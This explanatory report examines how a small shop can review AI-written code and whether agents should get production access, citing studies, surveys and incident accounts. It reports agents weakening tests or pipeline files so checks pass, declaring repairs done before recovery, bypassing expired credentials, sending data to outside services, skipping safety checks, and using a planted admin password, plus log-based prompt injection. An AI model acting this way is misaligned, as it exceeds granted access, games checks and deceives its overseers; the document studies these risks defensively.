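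An AI reviewer can now give the required approval. GitHub's Copilot only leaves comments by default, but an administrator can let its approval count toward the required number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September. If the bookshop turns this on, requires one approval and uses auto-merge, its agent could write a change, Copilot could approve it, and the pipeline could deploy it without anyone seeing it.

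The feature is in public preview and is off by default. An organisation can keep it off for all its repositories, or a repository's administrator can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, such as documentation. Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, notes in *GitHub Copilot code review* that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so a change can alter the rules for its own review. Copilot also skips some kinds of file, including those that manage dependencies. AWS recommends reviewing code with a different model from the one that wrote it, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots.

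A developer may also approve work that she asked an agent to do. GitHub prevents this only for its own agent, and only in repositories that require approvals, according to *Review output from Copilot*. For another company's agent, the team can require two human approvals so that at least one comes from someone else, but this doubles the number of reviews.

Finally, an agent may be able to edit the tests that check its work. AWS warns that an agent asked to fix a bug might also disable an unreliable test. If that test checked that the shop never charges a customer twice, the remaining tests would pass and the pull request would look healthy. Pipeline files carry the same risk. GitHub normally runs the pull request's own version of a workflow, so an agent's edit can take effect before anyone merges it. If the edit causes GitHub to skip a check, that check still counts as satisfied.

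GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes the remedy, a rule that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files. The bookshop should apply it to the workflow folder, Copilot's review instructions and the file that names the code owners. Applying it to every test would be tiresome, because most good changes add tests and the rule would require approval for new tests as well as weakened ones. The shop could instead keep the few tests that guard payments and orders in their own folder and apply the rule to that folder.

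### What one company did with twice as many pull requests

These settings ensure that a person approves each change, but not that the person has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the logs of the company's AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

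| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. AI use explains only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

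Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded partly with more human review but mostly with automation. The figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large.

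The remaining human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Pull requests had become longer, which should have given reviewers more to comment on, although a reviewer may read a simple change and find nothing wrong. Near the end of the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

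### What a flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that the company merged changed little, from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share that reversed an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because engineers should have had to undo more changes if reviewers had started missing many obvious faults that they used to catch. The result may also mean that ordinary review never stopped as many faults as people assume.

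The revert rate misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that engineers repair with a new change. The researchers estimate that by the end of the study, AI use had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the week after a change was merged, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix if the change was AI-labelled, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The test is coarse because the data didn't show whether the fix touched the same files.

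The number of bad changes can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If the bookshop reverts one change in a hundred and merges 20 a day, it has about one revert every five working days. At 42 merges a day, it has about two in the same period, and customers experience each of them. The rate also barely reflects rare disasters. A migration that deleted four million orders would count as one revert among the company's 196,212 pull requests, and reverting the code would not restore the orders.

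The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because once an automated reviewer can approve changes, a steady rate no longer shows that people are accepting the same proportion of them.

### Twenty requests a day become forty-two

Suppose the bookshop has grown, and its engineers now open 20 pull requests a day and spend 30 minutes reviewing each one. That takes 10 hours a day, or two hours each for five reviewers. If the number of requests grows by the same factor as at He and colleagues' company, the shop gets 41.8 a day and has to choose among these responses:

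| Response | Review hours per day | Minutes per request read | Requests nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything as before | 20.9 | 30 | 0 |
| Keep to 10 hours and read everything faster | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Keep to 10 hours and read as carefully as before | 10 | 30 | About 22 |

The first response takes more than four hours of each reviewer's day. The actual time is probably higher, because the requests may also get longer. If review time grew in proportion to the median length in the study, each request would take 52 minutes, and the five reviewers would spend a total of about 36 hours a day on reviews, nearly all of their working time.

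The calculation assumes that an AI-written change takes as long to review as any other, but the evidence for this is mixed. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, after accounting for author, month and size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have received simpler tasks. Neither study's figure is a measure of reading time, since a pull request can wait all day before a reviewer opens it.

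### How often nobody reviews

Studies of public code give very different figures for how often changes are reviewed. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern is reversed for changes written without AI. The finding is worrying because contributors who own little of the code presumably know it least.

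*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found much more review at 224 organisations with public AI projects. About 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, a rate that hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

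Changes from accounts that submitted in bulk received far less human review. The researchers identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study. Among repositories active throughout the study, the later figure was about 40%. The researchers selected the accounts by volume, so some may have used conventional automation rather than AI.

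Where people still review code, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others. Longer changes could explain some of this decline even if reviewers are just as careful, because a reviewer may have one objection to a design whether it takes 50 lines or 500. The study can detect AI use only when it leaves a trace, so its "non-AI" group certainly includes some AI-written code.

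Whether anyone reviews an agent's work seems to depend more on the project than on the tool. Many open-source projects have one active maintainer and nobody else to ask for a review. A company can require a second person to review changes, so the bookshop should count its own unreviewed merges before considering the percentage reported elsewhere.

### Surveys on checking and outages

SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, surveyed 1,100 developers for a report in January 2026. According to TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. This check is the developer's own, before a colleague reviews the code, and the 48% excludes developers who check most changes but not all.

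*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The leaders worked at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

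The 81% is less alarming than it sounds, because a large company has many incidents in six months. If AI helps write most of its code, at least one incident will probably involve AI, even if that code is safer than code people write. To show which is safer, the survey would need to compare faults per change for both kinds of code. An incident "linked to" AI was also not necessarily caused by it.

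Other vendors have published similar figures. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a survey of American engineers and their leaders. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) reports how technology leaders said AI code performed after release, and Tarre (2026) describes the sample in *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production*. Lightrun polled people who run live systems, and Knowles (2026) describes the poll in *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*.

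| Sponsor | What it sells | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SonarSource | Code scanning | 1,100 developers | 48% always check AI code before committing it |
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders, US and UK | 81% had an incident linked to AI coding tools in six months |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 engineers and leaders, US | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident |
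| New Relic | Monitoring of live systems | 200 technology leaders, US | 78% report more incidents with AI code |
| Lightrun | Debugging of live systems | 200 operations leaders, US, UK and EU | 43% of AI code needs manual debugging in production |

Each survey's sponsor reported a shortage of what it sells. The answers are also opinions and estimates, often from managers who don't review code themselves. New Relic's survey may have the most useful result. Most of its respondents rated AI-generated code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it was live. If those answers are accurate, a reviewer's good opinion of code may be a poor guide to how it will behave in production.

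### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week, including one that blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Its report, as summarised by The Decoder, drew on an internal email and a briefing that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes".

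Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting behind the story was a routine weekly review, and said elsewhere that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times says it saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The published accounts therefore don't establish that these requirements exist. They would be separate from the peer review for production access that Amazon announced after the Kiro outage.

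A rule like the reported one would have two weaknesses. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end. If AI wrote as much of the code from junior and mid-level engineers, senior engineers would have to approve almost everything they submit. The rule would also not cover the incident Amazon describes, because an engineer who acts on an agent's advice may have no AI-written code for anyone to approve.

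### Spending review time where it matters

If reviewers can't read everything carefully, the team has to decide what they may skim. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. AWS suggests a lighter review for routine changes, and a thorough one with a second reviewer for security-sensitive or unfamiliar code.

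Suppose the bookshop classes 25 of its 42 daily requests as low risk and gives each five minutes, while the other 17 still get half an hour each. Review then takes about 10.6 hours a day, close to what the team spent before the increase. This works only if the requests are classified correctly, so people should write rules that classify them by the files they change, instead of letting the agent choose. Changes to migrations, payments, sign-in, server files and the pipeline always get the full review, however short they are. GitHub gives the example of requiring a data team to review every change to a database script.

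Rules that judge a change's risk by the files it touches miss dangerous changes in ordinary files. For example, a change to the page that displays past orders might add a line that issues a refund. The team can look for such mistakes by fully reviewing a random sample of the changes classed as low-risk, such as one in ten. If it keeps finding serious faults, the low-risk category is too broad.

Bodkin and colleagues propose another use of sampling, designed for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Nobody has tried this, and the bookshop has little need for an independent auditor. But a colleague could pick a few changes each week and ask the developer, "What happens to existing orders when this runs?" Her answers would show whether she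 had read what her agent wrote.

AWS also suggests doing some of the review before the agent starts. People approve a specification that lists what must change and what must stay the same, which is usually shorter than the code and easier to argue about. The agent can still depart from it, so tests and a second model compare the finished code with the specification. This saves the most time on large features, since the specification for a one-line fix may be longer than the fix itself.

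### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, the pipeline gives a new version to a small share of customers first and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong, so a faulty change that passed review harms fewer people. The team can also catch some faults before the merge by configuring GitHub to require a successful deployment to staging.

Suppose the bookshop handles 200 checkouts an hour and sends 5% of them, or 10 an hour, to the new version. If a fault breaks 2% of checkouts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the first hour is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After 24 hours and 240 checkouts, the chance is over 99%. A large retailer might get the same evidence within a minute, but a small shop has to wait longer or send a larger share of its customers to the new version.

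Automatic rollback restores the previous version when too many requests fail, as in Anthropic's staging example. AWS's pipeline service can also halt or roll back a stage when one of its steps fails. Automatic rollback works well for crashes and error pages, but it will miss a wrong price or a page that shows one customer another's address, because the server reports those requests as successful.

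Database changes need separate treatment, because the old and new versions of the site usually share one database. A migration that deletes a column affects every customer at once, even if only 5% of them see the new pages. To prevent this, teams usually split the work. The bookshop can add a new column and release the code that uses it, then delete the old column weeks later in a separate change that a person approves.

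The team also has to protect the files that set the percentages and error limits, or an agent could raise the limit along with its change. Even then, a staged release that advances automatically isn't a gate, since the change reaches some live customers without anyone approving it. The shop can add a gate by having an engineer approve the move from 5% of customers to all of them. She could check a day of error counts as well as the code, though the first customers would already have used a version that nobody had read.

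## The case for giving agents some production access

When a staged release starts to fail, most of the evidence of the cause is in the live system. The imaginary bookshop's agent wrote much of the code, so it might find the fault quickly, but the shop has cut it off from the logs and orders that would show what went wrong. Some companies consider this a waste and give agents limited access to production.

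### What Envoy lets its AI read

Envoy sells security and compliance software and keeps records of who entered which building and when. In *When writing the code is the easy part*, Mun (2026), an engineering manager there, explains why the company gave an AI read access to production. He argues that AI already wrote code well and that the harder work comes after release, when engineers have to confirm that a feature works, notice when it stops and find out why. Doing this by hand meant checking four or five tools, each with its own login and only part of the information. A model can follow a single event through all of them.

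Mun also argues that teams put off some changes for a year because nobody knows what they will break. An AI that can read the real data, including odd cases that nobody wrote down, can work out where a migration would fail before anyone runs it in production. The bookshop has the same problem, since its team can learn little about four million live orders from two hundred staging ones.

At Envoy, an engineer opens a ticket and, once a person approves it, can use the AI for a short time on read-only copies of the databases. The AI reaches them through an internal connector that has no commands for writing or deleting. The connector replaces sensitive values with stand-ins before the data reaches the model. The same value always gets the same stand-in, so the model can match records that belong to one person without receiving that person's identity. If a safety step can't run, the request fails.

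This arrangement would still break the UIS DevOps rule, because the AI uses a credential that reads production data. The stand-ins reduce what a leak would expose, but they don't make the records anonymous. Somebody who knows that a colleague arrives at 6:10 every morning could probably pick out that colleague's records. Mun describes replacing database columns but gives no detail about free-text logs, where names turn up in unexpected places.

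Mun says that checking a feature used to take half an hour and now takes about ten seconds, and that finding the cause of a fault has gone from an hour to a minute or two. These are a manager's estimates, and he doesn't report how many investigations were run or how many gave wrong answers. He also says Envoy can run the same questions on a schedule, but it isn't clear how that fits with a short-lived ticket that a person has to open.

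### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair some of them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. After running the agent in production for a year, its developers concluded that restriction is "only half the answer". They limit it with narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but they argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system manually.

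They think the other half is to put the controls where the agent can't reach them, so that more of its actions are safe to run unattended. They reached this view after four failures of their own, none involving an attacker. In one, the agent replaced the expired token by reconstructing the sign-in procedure. In another, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a customer's password in a repository and repeated it in its report, then stored the password in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

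The remaining failure changed a live system. The agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent should have stopped. Instead it matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

Most of what the team built afterwards still restricts the agent, but in other ways. The agent's code now runs in its own virtual machine, with outgoing connections blocked by default. A proxy outside the machine adds credentials to the agent's requests, each valid only for a single tool call, destination and operation. The team therefore objects mainly to relying on approvals, and a company that believes in strict isolation could agree with much of that objection.

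Under the current rule, the agent can read without asking, needs a person's approval before any change, and can't delete anything. The team wants to replace this rule with a separate program that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. The agent could then restart a disposable test machine without approval, but it would have to wait for a person before restarting a critical service or taking any action whose evidence was missing or out of date.

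The developers describe this scoring as the least settled part of their design. They also write that the agent already takes actions classified as low-risk. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that every change needs approval, unless the two statements describe different stages of the work. Even under the new scheme, people would remain responsible for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

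### Whether agents shorten outages

Microsoft's figures for Azure SRE Agent, which it sells, are large but hard to interpret. When it made the agent generally available, Microsoft reported more than 35,000 incidents mitigated inside the company and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Elsewhere, it reported the same number of incidents "handled autonomously" and over 50,000 hours saved in nine months. Saving 20,000 hours a month for nine months would total 180,000, so both figures can be right only if most of the saving came near the end of that period.

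In August, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services. If every change needs approval, a person presumably repaired many of the incidents "handled autonomously" after the agent investigated them. None of these figures shows how often the agent was wrong, and there seems to be no independent measurement of the product.

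Studies of similar systems give mixed results. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025), D'Antonio and Xie, both AWS employees, followed eight on-call engineers through 232 production incidents. An agent read the team's runbooks (written repair instructions) and logs, then posted an assessment on each new ticket, usually within about 36 seconds. The engineers did the repairs.

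Repair times fell in the later weeks of the first phase, which D'Antonio and Xie thought might show that the system worked, but the fall didn't last. Their weekly totals imply that the average alarm ticket stayed open for about 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The study had no control group, and a ticket can stay open long after the engineers understand the fault, so the agent may have sped up diagnosis without affecting this number. D'Antonio and Xie regretted that they couldn't measure time to diagnosis.

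*Diviner* (2026) reports that, across several thousand incidents in large-scale infrastructure, the median time from detection to mitigation was about one-third as long when engineers used an agent that looks for root causes. But engineers may have used the agent more often on faults that were quicker to fix anyway, and the comparison can't separate that from the agent's own effect.

Benchmarks test repairs more directly, by planting faults in working copies of real systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems. Depending on the agent and model, the diagnosis was right in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases and the repair worked in 40.4% to 78.5%. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time.

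The agents in Incident-Arena typically made their first correct change within a few minutes, but often went wrong afterwards. In 672 trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution and still failed. In about half of these, the agent declared the system repaired before it had recovered. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, for example by raising a limit too far after already fixing it.

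### The argument and its premises

Put together, the case for limited access runs roughly as follows:

1. Much operational work needs evidence from the live system.
2. People make the same errors as agents when they have the same permissions.
3. Strict bans push staff to copy data and commands by hand.
4. So limited, logged access is safer than a ban that staff evade.

The first premise is true of diagnosis, and the benchmarks suggest why copying evidence by hand is a poor substitute for direct access. Trials in Incident-Arena averaged 68 steps, so if an engineer took a minute to carry each result to the agent, the investigation would take over an hour. She could export logs in advance, but she would have to guess what the agent would need. This is a good reason to let the agent run its own queries, but it doesn't show that the agent needs customers' names or the ability to change anything.

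Amazon relied on the second premise after its Cost Explorer outage, when it said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but an organisation deciding who should hold that role needs to know how often engineers and agents would each do so.

The number of errors depends on the number of actions as well as the error rate. Suppose an engineer takes 12 actions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, while an agent takes 120 and gets 1% wrong. On average, the engineer makes 0.24 errors an hour and the agent makes 1.2, five times as many. But if both need the same number of actions to fix a fault, the agent makes half as many errors per fix. The hourly comparison is the right one if the company uses the agent's speed to do more work, and the comparison per fix is right if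 it uses that speed to do the same work sooner.

Very little evidence compares people and agents directly. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 106 fault scenarios in working PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators repaired the fault safely 93.4% of the time, while the best automated system did so 17.9% of the time. Across all the automated runs, 19.6% fixed the fault and 12.4% fixed it safely, which suggests that more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint.

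These results are strong evidence that agents don't yet repair databases as reliably as experts do. They are weaker evidence about newer models, since the database agents in the test ran on GPT-5.5. They also concern difficult repairs, whereas the second premise is about accidental damage in ordinary work. Nobody seems to have published how often people and agents cause such damage when doing the same production work.

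Agents may also judge danger differently than people do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as rolling back a release, with some instructions vaguer than others. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, the agents touched the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A careful engineer would probably hesitate more when production was at risk, though the study didn't test people. It also used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and turned off all confirmation prompts.

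Even if people and agents did make the same errors, a company could reasonably stop both from running commands in production. Kyler Middleton replied to Amazon in TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to do so either.

The third premise is plausible, but there is almost no evidence for it. The UK Government warns that bans lead staff to use unapproved tools, and Anthropic's figures show that people click through prompts that interrupt them. Neither shows how often a policy that keeps agents out leads engineers to paste live data into a chatbot or copy its commands back into production. A company could ask its own engineers, but they have an obvious reason not to answer honestly.

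How much engineers evade the rule also depends on what the company offers instead. An engineer can copy live data by hand only if she has access to it herself. If the bookshop narrows her standing access and gives her a quick way to export logs without customers' details, she has less opportunity and less reason to break the rule.

The conclusion compares limited access with a ban that fails, so it doesn't show that limited access is better than a ban that works. It also assumes that staff stop evading the rule once the agent has some access. But an engineer whose agent can only read the live database may still paste the agent's suggested command into her terminal.

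Logging is the strongest part of the argument, because a database can record every query an agent makes, while a paste into a chat window may leave no record the company can see. But the record has to come from the database or the proxy, not from the agent. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on tasks with hidden hazards. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had reached its turn limit.

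### What limited access still exposes

An agent that can only read can still disclose what it reads, as one did when it sent a screenshot to an outside service. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets before they reach the model, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

The agent's conversations also become worth stealing, because they gather evidence from many systems in one place. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the agent's gateway. According to Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026), the researcher Yanir Tsarimi found that outsiders could observe the agent's activity, including its exchanges with users, without proper authentication.

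Live logs can carry prompt injection as well. The attack in *LogJack* (2026) requires only some influence over the error messages an application writes to its logs, and no cloud permissions. At the bookshop, such a message might include a customer's courier note. A read-only agent couldn't carry out a malicious instruction in the note, but it might give the engineer a false diagnosis and a harmful repair to approve.

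If an agent has write access, a hidden instruction can cause damage directly, even under narrow permissions. The least-privilege accounts in Kaya and colleagues' study couldn't drop tables but could usually delete rows. On four of the database systems, deletions requested by a hidden instruction caused between a third and slightly over half of the remaining losses of original data.

Agents' speed makes them harder to supervise. Microsoft says an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A person watching the session is therefore a weak control over individual actions. Limits have to be in place beforehand, such as a cap on the number of changes or a delay before any deletion takes effect.

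Small permissions also tend to grow. At its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) announced preview connectors that let Azure SRE Agent investigate systems at AWS and Google Cloud too. This helps companies with servers at all three, but it also widens what a hijacked agent could read. Microsoft's developers found that a connector could expand what it did without notice after they had approved it, and that an action they had blocked in one tool was still available through another route.

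An agent can also expand its own access. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a table, and in 24 of 4,032 least-privilege trials an agent read it and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. The overall rate is low because most agents never came across the credential. One model came across it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Read access to a table that contains a password can therefore become write access. The bookshop could set an expiry date on every permission it gives an agent and repeat the reachability procedure before renewing it.

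### Three designs for one failing payment service

Suppose the bookshop's card payments start failing at eight on a Friday evening, stopping two in five checkouts. A fault in that afternoon's release makes the payment service leave a database connection open whenever a bank declines a card, and the service has now run out of connections. Restarting it would help for about an hour. Rolling back to the previous release would solve the problem, and there are no database changes to undo.

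Under the first design, the agent has no access to production. The engineer on call takes 10 minutes to reach her laptop. She spends another 25 exporting logs, removing customers' details and passing the rest to the agent, which twice needs something she left out. A colleague's approval and the rollback take 10 more.

Under the second arrangement, the agent can read logs and a copy of the database in which stand-ins replace personal data. It starts work when the alarm sounds, and its report is ready when the engineer opens her laptop. She checks the report in four minutes, and the approval and rollback again take 10 minutes.

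Under the third arrangement, the agent can also ask the deployment service to restart a payment server after it finishes the payments in progress, roll back to the previous approved release if no migration has run since, or replace the checkout with a notice asking customers to come back later. It can't issue refunds, repeat charges or edit orders. The agent chooses the rollback after six minutes and alerts the engineer.

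The shop handles 200 checkouts an hour, so about 80 customers an hour can't pay. All the times are invented.

| | No access | Read-only access | Fixed list of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the rollback | 45 | 24 | 6 |
| Failed checkouts | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| Main gain | The agent has no live control and sees only what the engineer exports | Fast diagnosis, with a person still deciding | Repair starts before anyone reaches a laptop |
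| Main risk | A longer outage, and copying by hand | Disclosure, or a false diagnosis that the engineer accepts | A wrong repair before anyone sees it |

Envoy uses the second design. Microsoft's current rule also lets the agent propose a repair for a person to approve. Anthropic's unattended rollback is a short version of the third design. On these numbers, read-only access gets more than half of the possible saving.

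It is hard to guarantee that a repair can be reversed. If the service restarted a payment server during a payment, a customer might pay without getting an order, and a second restart would not fix that. The notice is easy to remove, but someone who got a malicious instruction into the logs could use it to close the shop. The deployment service should therefore allow each repair only once an hour and call the engineer every time.

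The service itself also has to enforce the list. In 448 of the Incident-Arena trials, the agent failed after making a settings change that the task didn't permit, and in at least 57 of those it changed the right setting by too much. Another 782 failures involved repairs that didn't last, and a restart wouldn't be a lasting repair in this case either.

The bookshop may not need an agent to choose the repair for a fault this simple. An automatic rollback that starts when too many payments fail would do the same job. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) reports that agents almost never resolved a fault from start to finish on its benchmark, and that the strongest methods relied heavily on explicit rules. An agent is more useful when choosing a repair takes judgement, but it is also more likely to choose wrongly in those cases.

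The shop can work out how often the agent may be wrong before the list stops being worthwhile. Compared with read-only access, a correct choice saves 24 checkouts. Suppose a wrong one closes the checkout and costs 200. If the agent chooses wrongly with probability p, the list is worth having only if

(1 − p) × 24 > p × 200

which means that p has to be below about 10.7%. The benchmarks can't supply this number. The best configuration in Incident-Arena failed 35.7% of the time, but many failed repairs would leave the shop no worse off than before, and most of the tasks were harder than this one.

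The shop could make its own estimate of p by keeping the agent read-only, having it name the repair it would choose in each incident, and recording whether the engineer agrees. The agent would need to choose correctly 27 times in a row for the shop to be 95% confident that p is below 10.7%. With one such incident a month, that would take more than two years, and the shop would probably have changed models several times by then.
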